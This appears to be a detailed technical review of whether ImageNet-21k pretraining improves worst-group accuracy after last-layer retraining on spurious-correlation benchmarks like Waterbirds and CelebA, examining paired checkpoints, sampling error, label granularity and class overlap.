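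The line suggests that ImageNet-21k pretraining may simply produce better networks, which recover more accuracy as any better network does. If it had a special benefit for robustness, the ImageNet-21k networks would lie above the line formed by the ImageNet-1k networks, with higher recovered WGA at the same average accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues fitted one line per dataset and did not test the two label sets separately. They compared transformers with convolutional networks and saw no qualitative difference.

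A correlation across networks from AlexNet to ConvNeXt-XLarge may be too coarse to settle the choice between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k. That choice usually concerns strong networks, and including both very weak and very strong networks can produce a high correlation even if small differences in average accuracy predict nothing among the strong ones.

CXR-14 is the exception. Refitting raised the default network's worst-group AUC there only from 68.8% to 71.6%, and many networks were hard to improve at all. The authors suspect that ordinary training already weights the features correctly on this dataset, since relying on the chest drain does not necessarily hurt the other groups.

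### Pairs with the same architecture

Izmailov and colleagues list four sizes of ConvNeXt and four of ViT, each available with either ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k pretraining, so they could have compared the two label sets directly. But they show these results as points in plots, and the recovered worst-group accuracies they state for ConvNeXt are all from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

ConvNeXt-Large recovered 94.3% WGA on Waterbirds after ImageNet-21k pretraining alone and 97.2% when training on ImageNet-1k followed. This 2.9-point gain is weak evidence against the idea that a very large set of classes is what makes the features useful, since a final stage with only 1,000 classes might then be expected to undo part of the benefit. It is weak because the two checkpoints may differ in other ways.

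Yang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 and ViT-Base from public weights and reported the missing pairs of base and recovered WGA under two conditions. In the first, they knew each image's group and chose the training settings with the highest validation WGA. In the second, they ignored the groups and chose the training settings by accuracy on the worse class.

| Waterbirds | Base, 1k | Base, 21k | Gain | Recovered, 1k | Recovered, 21k | Gain |
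|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, groups known | 76.5% | 74.5% | −2.0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, groups unknown | 67.0% | 74.5% | 7.5 | 89.6% | 88.3% | −1.3 |
| ViT-Base, groups known | 51.2% | 69.9% | 18.7 | 80.4% | 87.2% | 6.8 |
| ViT-Base, groups unknown | 49.4% | 69.9% | 20.5 | 81.2% | 88.9% | 7.7 |

After the last layer is refit, ViT-Base retains a little over a third of the base gain and ResNet-50 retains none. Yang and colleagues write that moving to larger pretraining sets "almost always" brings a significant increase on Waterbirds, but their summary covers several training methods together and does not hold for a ResNet-50 with a refit last layer.

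The ResNet-50 rows again show how fragile base WGA is. ERM ignores groups, so the two ImageNet-1k figures, 76.5% and 67.0%, differ only because of how the model was selected. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 7.5-point gain from ImageNet-21k in the second row. Recovered WGA changed by only 0.6 points.

DFR worked almost as well without group labels on Waterbirds. In that setting, Yang and colleagues balanced the two classes instead of the four groups, which also balanced the groups because the Waterbirds validation set splits each class evenly between its two groups. CelebA's validation set is not evenly split, and in their main experiments the WGA of a ResNet-50 after DFR fell from 90.4% with group labels to 73.7% without them.

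Yang and colleagues do not identify the checkpoints used for these pairs. They describe ImageNet-21k as the full collection but cite Ridnik and colleagues for it. If they used Ridnik and colleagues' ResNet-50 weights, the network was trained on the smaller ImageNet-21K-P and may have started from ImageNet-1k weights. The tuning is probably better than in the larger study, since the benchmark's usual procedure tries 16 random combinations of settings for each method.

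The ViT-Base gain might also reflect an unusually weak ImageNet-1k network. Yang and colleagues tested a third ViT-Base, pretrained on only ImageNet-1k images with DINO, a method that learns without labels. It recovered 90.2% WGA with groups known and 90.0% without, one to three points above the ImageNet-21k network and about nine above the one trained with ImageNet-1k labels. So the ImageNet-1k images were enough for a ViT-Base to learn good bird features, and the weaker result came from the supervised training on them. Ghosal and Li's comparison of DeiT with DeiT-III supports this, since changing only the training recipe raised base WGA by 25 points.

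Pretraining on even larger datasets did not clearly improve WGA after last-layer retraining. ViT-Base pretrained on SWAG, a collection of 3.6 billion Instagram images labeled with their hashtags, had a base WGA of 82.7%, 13 points higher than with ImageNet-21k. After last-layer retraining, the two were within 0.3 points of each other in both settings. For CLIP encoders, which learn to match images with captions and were pretrained on 400 million or more image-text pairs, retraining recovered only 75.5% to 78.4%.

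Yang and colleagues tested the same pairs on two other image datasets, CheXpert and NICO++. The CheXpert task is to judge whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, and the groups combine that label with race and gender. NICO++ has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, such as grass or water, and some combinations are missing from the training data.

| Recovered WGA | CheXpert, 1k | CheXpert, 21k | NICO++, 1k | NICO++, 21k |
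|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, groups known | 72.2% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, groups unknown | 75.4% | 69.9% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| ViT-Base, groups known | 70.1% | 69.1% | 0.0% | 18.0% |
| ViT-Base, groups unknown | 71.5% | 71.3% | 16.7% | 38.0% |

ImageNet-21k pretraining lowered recovered WGA in all four CheXpert comparisons, though by very little in the last one. It's not surprising that the larger label set did not help, because X-rays look very different from the photographs in either set. On NICO++, recovered WGA rose in all four comparisons, but NICO++ has hundreds of groups with at most about 50 test images each, so the lowest accuracy among them depends heavily on chance. Refitting also often lowered WGA on NICO++. With groups known, it lowered the ImageNet-21k ViT-Base from 48.0% to 18.0%, so these scores are a poor measure of feature quality.

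More recent papers on last-layer methods have mostly used other backbones. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) fine-tunes a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k for Waterbirds and CelebA. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) freezes CLIP networks. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) also freezes its backbones, but it studies whether background information can be removed from the features. The comparison between the two label sets therefore depends largely on the four pairs of Waterbirds figures from Yang and colleagues.

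### Linear classifiers without balanced data

Mehta, Albiero and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers on features from frozen networks and reached 90.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (*You Only Need a Good Embeddings Extractor to Fix Spurious Correlations*). Their experiment resembles DFR with a frozen backbone, except that they fitted the classifier to the skewed training set and used group labels only to choose among nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Their results, like the scores of Ghosal and Li's linear classifiers, are therefore not recovered WGA.

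The skewed data make a large difference: their frozen ResNet-50 scored 69.7%, against 88.2% with the balanced refit.

The study compares ImageNet-1k pretraining with SWAG alone and with SWAG followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. It includes no ImageNet-21k networks. RegNetY is a family of convolutional networks, and GF measures the computation needed per image.

| Frozen network | ImageNet-1k | SWAG | SWAG, then ImageNet-1k |
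|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetY 16GF | 64.6% | 80.8% | 83.1% |
| RegNetY 32GF | 67.2% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RegNetY 128GF | not tested | 84.4% | 87.4% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 65.3% | 74.9% | 77.8% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 66.7% | 78.9% | 87.1% |
| ViT-Huge/14 | not tested | 82.1% | 90.1% |

In the four complete rows, SWAG alone adds 10 to 16 points of worst-group accuracy. Much of this gain might disappear if the last layer were refit on balanced data. For the fine-tuned ViT-Base in *Change is Hard*, replacing ImageNet-1k with SWAG raised worst-group accuracy by 31.5 points before last-layer retraining and by 7.1 points after it.

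Mehta and colleagues found that among networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, larger ones did hardly better than smaller ones. RegNetY scored 67.5% at 800MF and 67.2% at 32GF, which needs 40 times as much computation, and ResNet-50 beat both ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Larger networks did clearly better only after pretraining on SWAG, much as BiT's widest network was the best of its family only after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the frozen ConvNeXt's lead on Waterbirds, though its design and training recipe might.

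The last column shows the same pattern as ConvNeXt-Large. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k after training on the larger set raised worst-group accuracy for all six networks, by two to eight points. The smaller label set may help, perhaps because its labels are cleaner and more consistent. Differences in image size may also contribute, since Mehta and colleagues do not give each network's input resolution. Image size can have a large effect. In *$A^2$* (2026), a small network trained without labels scored 72.7% on its worst Waterbirds group at the standard setting and 81.6% with images 518 pixels on a side.

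### Sampling error

The worst group in these benchmarks can be small enough for chance to produce a visible gap. The smallest test groups have 642 images in Waterbirds and 180 in CelebA. Mehta and colleagues report 2,255 images in each Waterbirds landbird group, though they swap the names of the two bird classes. LaBonte and colleagues report 2,225, which is probably a misprint, since only 2,255 gives the test set's total of 5,794 images.

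If a network's true accuracy on a group is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For two networks with independent errors, the gap in standard errors is

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}}$$

A value above about 2 is the usual sign that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

| Recovered WGA compared | $n$ | Gap | $z$ |
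|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, frozen: ResNet-50 (1k) and ConvNeXt-Large (21k), 88.2% and 94.0% | 642 | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Waterbirds, fine-tuned: the same two, 91.1% and 94.3% | 642 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Waterbirds: ViT-Base pair, groups known, 80.4% and 87.2% | 642 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Waterbirds: ResNet-50 pair, groups unknown, 89.6% and 88.3% | 642 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| CelebA, fine-tuned: ResNet-50 (1k) and ConvNeXt-Large (21k then 1k), 89.4% and 92.2% | 180 | 2.8 | 0.9 |

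The frozen Waterbirds gap and the ViT-Base gain are too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but the CelebA gap could be. The CelebA gap remains inconclusive when calculated with the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for the ResNet-50, which gives a $z$ of about 1.2. The same calculation applies to the frozen ConvNeXt-XLarge, which also recovered 88.3%, so even the benefit of fine-tuning ConvNeXt on CelebA is uncertain. The ResNet-50 pair showed no gap on 642 images, but the margin of error is about three points either way, so ImageNet-21k could still help that network a little.

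These calculations assume that the worst group is always one of the smallest, which may be wrong after a balanced refit. For example, a single run cannot score 94.3% on 642 images, because 605 correct answers give 94.2% and 606 give 94.4%. That figure is either an average of several runs or the accuracy on a landbird group. If the worst group in the frozen comparison was a landbird group for both networks, $z$ would be 6.9 instead of 3.7.

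The formula also wastes information by treating the errors as independent. Both networks classify the same images, and a photograph that fools one will often fool the other. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't help to decide which network is better. McNemar's test uses only the rest. If $b$ is the number of images that only the second network classifies correctly and $c$ the number that only the first does, then

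$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

On CelebA, 88.3% and 92.2% correspond to 159 and 166 correct answers out of 180, a difference of seven photographs. If the two networks' errors were independent, $b$ would be about 19 and $c$ about 12, which gives the same $z$ of 1.2 as before. But if the better network made no mistakes that the other avoided, $b$ would be 7, $c$ would be 0, and $z$ would rise to 2.6. The difference could therefore be noise or fairly good evidence, and we would need the image-by-image predictions, not just the published group accuracies, to determine which.

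Pairing also helps with the randomness of training. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) compares ways of preprocessing features before fitting the last layer and reports the difference between methods within each random seed. A comparison of label sets could pair its fine-tuning runs the same way.

Neither kind of pairing accounts for variation in pretraining itself. A second network trained on ImageNet-1k from a different random initialization would have somewhat different features and a different recovered WGA. Yang and colleagues compare published checkpoints, in effect one network per label set for each architecture. A significant result on the test images shows that one checkpoint is better than the other, but attributing the difference to the labels or images requires several pretraining runs on each label set.

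## Whether the gain comes from more images or from more classes

ImageNet-21k has both more images and more classes than ImageNet-1k, and the comparisons of recovered worst-group accuracy change the two together. Repeated pretraining runs could therefore establish that ImageNet-21k gives better features, but not why.

Let $N$ be the number of images, $K$ the number of classes and $m$ the mean number of images per class, so that $N = K \times m$. The step from ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k multiplies these quantities as follows:

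$$\underbrace{11.1}_{N} \approx \underbrace{21.8}_{K} \times \underbrace{0.51}_{m}$$

Because of this identity, no experiment can change only one of the three. Merging classes while keeping every image raises $m$. Taking fewer images from every class lowers $N$ and $m$, and dropping classes lowers $N$ and $K$.

"More classes" can mean finer labels for the same photographs or photographs of new kinds of things. ImageNet-21k adds both, along with some very general labels such as "animal".

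### What more images and finer labels could each do

More images may help because their variety produces more general features. A network trained on a few close-ups of gulls can recognise them by details that aren't visible in flight or at a distance. With more photographs, those details are missing more often, and training favours features that hold across poses, lighting and surroundings. Recovered WGA rises with average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, so anything that improves the network overall might raise it, with no need for a separate explanation based on labels. However, pretraining on 3.6 billion Instagram images gave a ViT-Base almost the same recovered WGA as pretraining on ImageNet-21k, so either the benefit of more images levels off or hashtags are much poorer labels than ImageNet-21k's.

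The argument for more classes is that finer labels make the network learn features that coarse labels don't require. Suppose a pretraining set has 1,000 photographs of birds, 50 for each of 20 species, and 1,000 photographs of dogs. If all the birds share one label, a feature that detects feathers is enough to classify every image. The loss is then close to zero, and little gradient remains to strengthen a detector for webbed feet. If each species has its own label, detecting feathers isn't enough to tell a gull from a sparrow, so the loss stays high until the network learns to detect feet, beaks or other features that differ between species.

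Last-layer retraining on Waterbirds freezes the backbone and refits only the last layer. If the backbone detects only feathers, a gull and a sparrow both give $z = 1$, and no last-layer weights can separate them. If it also detects webbed feet, the gull gives $z = (1, 1)$ and the sparrow gives $z = (1, 0)$, so a nonzero weight on the second feature is enough to separate them.

The "something else" could also be the sea, since photographs of gulls often show it, so finer labels may strengthen background features as well as bird features. This should affect base WGA more than recovered WGA, because a balanced refit can reduce the weight on background features. The example also exaggerates the difference between the two ImageNets, since ImageNet-1k already divides birds into many classes and ImageNet-21k divides them more finely.

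### A proof for a simplified network

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the argument for classes. It analyses a two-layer convolutional network trained by stochastic gradient descent on artificial images made of patches. Some patches contain a feature common to a whole superclass, like feathers in the example. About as many contain a feature specific to one subclass, like webbed feet, and the rest are noise. The features are uncorrelated and equally strong.

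Every training image is easy and contains both the common feature and the subclass feature. A hard test image lacks its superclass's common feature. It has faint traces of the other superclass's common feature and one patch of strong noise, so the network can classify it reliably only by the subclass feature.

At random initialization, the network responds about equally to all the features. With coarse labels, the common feature occurs in every image of a superclass, but each subclass feature occurs in only one of the $k$ subclasses. The neurons that detect the common feature therefore grow about $k$ times as fast. Once they classify the training images confidently, the gradient fades and the subclass detectors stop growing. If $d$ is the number of dimensions of a patch, the response to the common feature ends up at around $\log d$, and the response to a subclass feature is at most of the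 order of

$$\frac{\log d}{k}$$

The theorem assumes that $k$ grows faster than $\log d$, so this response shrinks towards zero as $d$ increases. The network then classifies nearly all easy images correctly but still misclassifies a substantial share of hard ones, even with far more training. When each subclass has its own label, the common feature and the subclass feature occur equally often within a class. Their detectors grow at similar rates, and the error approaches zero on both easy and hard images. This result requires $k$ to be no more than about $d^{0.4}$.

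A hard image resembles a waterbird on land because part of the picture suggests the wrong class. But in the proof the misleading part is noise, whereas in Waterbirds the background predicts the label throughout the training set. The proof also doesn't include anything like DFR. Hong and colleagues fix the output weights and classify each image by its highest-scoring subclass. DFR rescales every feature to unit standard deviation, which would amplify a weak foot detector along with its noise. A feature too weak to help in the theorem might therefore still be usable after DFR retrains the last layer.

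Real networks also keep more detail than the theorem predicts. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, studied an earlier version of the same question with AlexNet, an early convolutional network. They trained it on ImageNet-1k with the labels merged into 127 coarse classes, then used its features to find the nearest neighbours of images from fine classes whose labels it had never seen. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained on the fine labels themselves. Coarse labels weakened the fine features but were far from eliminating them. (Hong and colleagues describe their training set, which contains only easy images, as a deliberate exaggeration.)

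### The same images with coarser labels

In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023), an earlier version of the same work, Hong, Cui and colleagues changed the labels of ImageNet-21k but not its images. They moved each label up the WordNet tree by a fixed number of steps, which merged specific classes into broader ones. For each resulting set of labels, they pretrained a ViT-Base on the same 12.7 million images for 90 epochs, then tested it on ImageNet-1k by either fine-tuning the whole network or training only a linear classifier on its frozen features.

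| Pretraining classes | Mean images per class | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 583 | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| 5,995 | 2,126 | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| 2,281 | 5,587 | 80.3% | 75.7% |
| 519 | 24,554 | 77.5% | 69.0% |
| 160 | 79,646 | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| 38 | 335,351 | 72.8% | 57.4% |

A ViT-Base trained on ImageNet-1k alone reached 77.9%, a figure quoted from Dosovitskiy and colleagues. The network pretrained on 519 classes did no better, although it was trained on ten times as many images.

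If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of classes between 519 and 2,281, a network pretrained on all 12.7 million images with 1,000 classes would reach about 78.7%. The extra images would then account for roughly 0.8 points of the gain over the ImageNet-1k network, and the finer labels for the other 3.8 points.

That division probably overstates the effect of the labels. ImageNet-1k's classes are among the 21,843, so a network pretrained at the finest level has already been trained to distinguish the test classes, and merging the labels removes that training. The ImageNet-1k network had the same advantage, since all its pretraining labels were the test labels. It also trained for 300 epochs, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues fine-tuned at a different image size. Hong and colleagues ran the pretraining only once per level, but a steady fall across six levels is unlikely to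 be due to chance.

A second task avoids the overlap. Hong and colleagues tested how well networks classify whether the object in an ImageNet-21k image is a living thing, which splits the images about 43 to 57. They compared a ViT-Base pretrained on the 21,843 finest labels with one pretrained on the two-way label. After fine-tuning, the network with fine labels reached 93.4% and the other 92.1%. Both saw the same images, so the difference must come from the labels or from chance, since each network was trained only once. This is cleaner evidence that finer labels help, but the effect is only 1.3 points.

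Huh and colleagues found that the number of classes had a modest effect within ImageNet-1k as well. They kept all 1.2 million images but merged the labels into fewer classes, then pretrained AlexNet on them and fine-tuned it on other tasks. With 127 classes instead of 1,000, mean average precision for object detection on PASCAL fell from 58.3 to 55.5, and accuracy on SUN, which has 397 scene classes, fell from 52.2% to 48.7%. With 486 classes instead of 1,000, detection fell by 1.7 points and scene recognition by 0.8, while action recognition rose by 0.6. With no pretraining, detection scored 41.3 and scene recognition 35.7%.

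The two studies' results are compatible if fine labels help more on tasks that require finer distinctions. Sorting images into 1,000 ImageNet classes requires far more detail than finding PASCAL's 20 kinds of object. Waterbirds has only two labels, but each covers birds that look different from one another. The classifier has to group albatrosses with mallards and separate both from sparrows, which seems to require some of the detail that distinguishes species.

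### When finer labels stop helping

The benefit also depends on how people divide the images into classes. Hong and colleagues used half a million photographs from iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, and tested a ResNet-34 on 11 broad groups of organisms. They pretrained it on biological categories at several levels, on clusters of visually similar images, or on random labels. The baseline network used the 11 group labels in both stages, so it received as much training as the others.

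| Pretraining labels | Number of classes | Error on the 11 groups |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 groups themselves | 11 | 5.25% |
| Biological categories | 273 | 4.83% |
| Biological categories | 1,103 | 4.79% |
| Biological categories | 6,485 | 4.84% |
| Clusters within each group | 1,408 | 5.24% |
| Clusters across the whole set | 1,408 | 5.60% |
| Random labels | 1,408 | 6.10% |

Biological categories reduced the error by almost half a point, but a similar number of clusters did not help, and random labels made the network worse. Adding output classes evidently helps only if the divisions between them follow differences that matter for the later task.

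Hong and colleagues describe the results for biological categories as U-shaped, with the error rising again when the labels become too fine. For the ResNet-34, the rise is only 0.05 points, about the size of the run-to-run variation. It is clearer for a ResNet-50, whose error rose from 4.20% with 1,103 classes to 4.33% with 6,485.

They also split each ImageNet-1k class into two, four or eight clusters. Error on the original classes was 23.4% to 23.8%, compared with 23.3% without splitting. They attribute the lack of improvement to the small number of images per cluster, about 160 when a class is split into eight. That can't be the whole explanation, because training on the 6,485 iNaturalist categories beat the baseline with an average of only 77 images per category. Clusters may be poorer labels than species. Random splits of the ImageNet-1k classes did about as well as clusters, which also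 suggests that the clusters added little useful information.

ImageNet-21k only partly meets these standards. Its classes follow WordNet and have about 650 images each on average, which should be enough. But its labels are inconsistent, and the theory assumes labels without errors. The finest labels still did best in the WordNet experiment, so this inconsistency does not cancel their benefit, at least for ImageNet-1k accuracy.

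### A fixed number of images

Merging labels tests whether finer labels help when the images stay the same. Someone collecting a dataset has to choose instead between more classes and more images per class. Kornblith, Shlens and Le noted in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) that studies of fixed ImageNet features had reached conflicting conclusions about which matters more.

Huh and colleagues compared more images per class with more classes, using the same total number of images. They trained one AlexNet on all 1,000 classes with few images each, and another on a random selection of classes with 1,000 images each.

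| Total images | Detection, fewer classes | Detection, 1,000 classes | Scenes, fewer classes | Scenes, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 57.1 | 57.0 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| 250,000 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 45.7% | 46.7% |
| 125,000 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 42.2% | 42.3% |

Cutting the total from 500,000 images to 125,000 lowered the result by 6.5 to 8.4 points. How the images were divided among classes changed it by at most 2.3 points, and that figure is doubtful because the paper reports two detection scores for the network with 1,000 classes and 250 images per class. Using the other score, 54.6 instead of 52.5, would reduce the gap to 0.2 points.

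Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, repeated these comparisons with newer networks and measured robustness as well as accuracy. Their main task was to identify the species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, using iWildCam-WILDS, which has 182 species and 129,809 training images. One test set comes from the same cameras as the training images and the other from different cameras, where the surroundings are new. This task is therefore more similar to Waterbirds than object detection is, although its new backgrounds don't systematically point to the wrong species.

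They scored networks by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. Scores on the two test sets rise together along a line, so they measured effective robustness, the distance above that line:

$$\rho = F_{\text{new cameras}} - \beta(F_{\text{same cameras}})$$

Here $\beta$ is the score the line predicts on new cameras, given the score on familiar ones. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k lie on a higher line than networks trained from scratch. Ramanujan and colleagues altered the pretraining data, trained several architectures on each version and measured how far the line moved.

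The number of pretraining images had the clearest effect. The line dropped as the number fell, though 25,000 images, about a fifth of the number in iWildCam, still gave a distinct gain over training from scratch. With 5,000 the gain disappeared. When the total was fixed at 60,000 or 300,000 images, using four times as many classes with a quarter as many images in each made no difference.

Merging labels into fewer classes had a smaller effect. Going from 1,000 classes to 232 lowered the line only slightly, and going to 85 or 37 lowered it no further. The line dropped visibly again at 17 classes, but even networks pretrained with five classes were more robust than those trained from scratch.

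Ramanujan and colleagues found no detectable effect from the variety of images within a class. They used 16 broad classes, such as bird or furniture, and drew the images in each from 4, 8 or 12 of ImageNet-1k's narrower classes, keeping the total number of images constant. Results were nearly identical in all three cases. This counts somewhat against the idea that additional images help because they are more varied, although a threefold range is small compared with the difference between the two ImageNets. The subject of the classes and the source of the photographs also had little effect, but computer-generated fractals made much poorer pretraining data than natural images.

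This does not show that the ImageNet-21k gain comes mainly from having more images. The experiments that reduced the number of images before fine-tuning all started from ImageNet-1k or a smaller set, and the first million images may well matter more than the next thirteen million. Ramanujan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP networks pretrained on up to 400 million image-text pairs, and these fell on the same line as the ImageNet-1k networks. In a separate test without fine-tuning, they increased CLIP's pretraining data from 10 to 50 to 100 million image-text pairs, which barely changed its robustness on two altered versions of the ImageNet test. CLIP learns from captions, so neither result is a clean comparison with supervised pretraining, but neither suggests that robustness keeps rising with the number of images.

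Effective robustness also leaves out part of what recovered WGA measures. If pretraining raises scores on familiar and new cameras together, a network moves up along the line and $\rho$ stays the same, but recovered WGA counts the full improvement. The argument for images predicts this kind of improvement. Ramanujan and colleagues note that finer labels tended to raise the F1 scores themselves, so a small change in $\rho$ when labels are merged does not rule out a larger change in recovered WGA.

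Whether images or labels matter more also depends on the task. On DomainNet, which shows objects in several visual styles, Ramanujan and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining clearly helped with only one pair of styles, when networks trained on infographics had to classify sketches. Merging the ImageNet labels into 232 classes removed nearly all of that benefit, although the same change had barely mattered for wildlife camera photos. Using only 25,000 to 150,000 pretraining images removed much of the benefit but not all. Nobody seems to have established whether Waterbirds is more like the sketch task or the wildlife camera task.

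### What a linear classifier can use

Most of these results come from fine-tuning the whole network, while DFR fits only the last layer. In the WordNet experiment, reducing the labels from 21,843 classes to 519 lowered performance by 5 points with fine-tuning and 12.5 points with a frozen backbone. Fine-tuning apparently let the network learn much of what it had missed when pretrained on coarse labels. If the same holds for worst-group accuracy, finer pretraining labels should help most when the backbone stays frozen or the benchmark has too few images for the network to learn the missing features. ConvNeXt's lead over ResNet-50 does shrink after fine-tuning on both Waterbirds and CelebA, although those networks differ in much more than their labels.

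Fine labels can also be a disadvantage for a linear classifier. They had helped on the living-thing task after fine-tuning, but when the networks were frozen, the one pretrained on 21,843 classes reached only 87.5%, against 91.7% for the one pretrained on the two-way label. That lead is not surprising, because the two-way network had trained on the same distinction used in the test. But the result shows that a single linear boundary may not separate two broad groups of classes, even when the features are suited to telling thousands of those classes apart.

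This matters for Waterbirds, whose two labels are also broad groups of species. The problem is probably milder there, because CUB has only 200 species and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. If the backbone gives each species a well-separated average position, a linear classifier can divide those averages into any two groups, which it cannot do for every grouping of 21,843 classes. However, DFR fits the boundary on only 532 images, fewer than three per species.

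Huh and colleagues found another case in which extra data hurt a refitted last layer. They split ImageNet-1k into 522 classes that were mostly objects and 478 that were mostly living things. They trained an AlexNet on all 1,000 classes and refit its last layer for one half. It did worse than an AlexNet trained only on that half, despite having about twice as many training images. When they split the classes at random, so that similar classes fell on both sides, the extra data helped. AlexNet is small, so it may have had to divide its capacity between unrelated subjects. Larger networks may not have this problem, but the experiment shows that adding both images and classes does not guarantee better features for a linear classifier.

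ConvNeXt-Large has a higher recovered WGA on Waterbirds with a final training stage on ImageNet-1k (97.2%) than without it (94.3%). This is not necessarily evidence against finer labels, because that stage started from weights already trained on them. The model may have kept the features it learned from the finer labels while benefiting from cleaner labels, or from 1,000 classes that happen to include many birds.

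## Whether the gain comes from classes that match the benchmark

Izmailov and colleagues did not find the frozen ConvNeXt-Large's high score on Waterbirds surprising, because ImageNet-21k has classes for many of the benchmark's birds. If matching classes explain the gain, what the classes depict matters more than how many there are or how specific they are, and ImageNet-21k would help much less on a benchmark whose subjects are not among its classes.

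The pretraining classes may match the birds or the backgrounds in Waterbirds, or people and their hair in CelebA. Such a match helps a network recognise new pictures of the same thing. The pretraining set and the benchmark may also share photographs, which is a separate problem because a shared photograph only helps the network with a picture it has already seen.

### Bird species in the two class lists

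The class list in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* contains 59 kinds of bird, so a network learns a good deal about birds even from ImageNet-1k. About two dozen of these birds live on or beside water, including pelicans, herons, sandpipers and a merganser. This is consistent with the 88% worst-group accuracy that a frozen ImageNet-1k ResNet-50 recovers on Waterbirds.

However, only three of CUB's 200 species have their own class in ImageNet-1k: the European goldfinch, the indigo bunting and the red-breasted merganser. Another 13 fall under broader classes (three albatrosses, two pelicans, three jays, four hummingbirds and the dark-eyed junco). Male mallards and gadwalls would also fit the class "drake". The remaining species have at most a related bird among the classes.

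ImageNet-21k covers CUB much better. The table compares the two lists for one stretch of the WordNet order, the songbirds from thrashers to waxwings.

| Birds | CUB species | Own class in ImageNet-1k | Own class in ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrashers | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Creepers and nuthatches | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Swallows | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Tanagers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shrikes | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Bowerbirds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
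| Vireos | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Waxwings | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 22 | 0 | 15 |

The other seven species fall under a broader ImageNet-21k class, such as "vireo". ImageNet-1k has neither a matching class nor a broader one for any of the 22. Species have to be matched to classes by scientific name because common names can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet-21k has two classes called "tree swallow", and only one is the American bird in CUB. All 22 species are landbirds, so the proportion may differ for the seabirds and waterfowl.

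Many of the added bird classes have no counterpart in CUB. ImageNet-21k has about 80 classes for hawks, eagles, vultures, owls and other birds of prey, compared with four in ImageNet-1k, and CUB has none. These classes should do little for Waterbirds if overlap works by teaching the network about individual species. They should help if overlap works by teaching it about beaks, feet and plumage in general, but then the overlap explanation would be hard to distinguish from the argument that more and finer classes help.

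A class may also have too few images for the network to learn much from it. ImageNet-21K-P leaves out the smallest classes, so pretraining on it may have excluded some of the matching species.

### Scenery, people and hair

ImageNet-1k has ten classes of natural scenery, among them "lakeside", "seashore" and "sandbar", but none for forests, the land backgrounds in Waterbirds. It also has classes for piers, docks, canoes and other objects that people usually photograph near water. Training on ImageNet-1k labels therefore directly rewards a network for recognising water, while the network has to learn about forests from the backgrounds of animal photos.

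ImageNet-21k adds more scenery classes, including "peak" and "snow". These need not match the backgrounds in Waterbirds to affect how a network represents landscapes.

For CelebA, the two label sets differ most in their people categories. ImageNet-1k has three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet has 2,832, containing about 8.3% of its images, according to Hugging Face. That is roughly 1.2 million photographs, almost as many as in the ImageNet-1k training set.

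A network trained on those photographs doesn't necessarily learn about hair colour. A scuba diver differs from a bridegroom in clothing and equipment, and if most of the other people categories are similar, training on them would encourage features for faces and perhaps gender, but not for blond hair. The ImageNet-1k classes closest to hair are wig, hair slide, hair spray and hair dryer, which are all objects. ImageNet-21k may therefore match CelebA's spurious attribute, gender, better than its core feature, hair colour.

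The Winter 2021 release removed much of this overlap. According to Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, in *Supplementary material for Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*, it dropped every class under "person" but has only 2,674 fewer classes than the old release. If the old release had 2,832 people categories, at least 158 must remain. A paper that says only "ImageNet-21k" doesn't show which release its network was pretrained on, and this could matter for CelebA.

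### Shared photographs

Caltech warns on its CUB page that some of the images are also in ImageNet, so the CUB test set may overlap with the training data of networks pretrained on ImageNet. The overlap with ImageNet-1k is small. guopei, in *Overlap Between ImageNet and CUB*, compared file checksums and found 23 identical pairs. *Spatial Transformer Networks* had earlier reported 22 among the 5,794 test images.

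If those 22 images are spread evenly, two or three of them fall in each Waterbirds test group of 642 images. Even if all 22 were in one of these groups and the network would otherwise have misclassified every one, they would add only 3.4 points to its accuracy. Waterbirds also puts each bird on a new background, so the network never sees the full original picture again.

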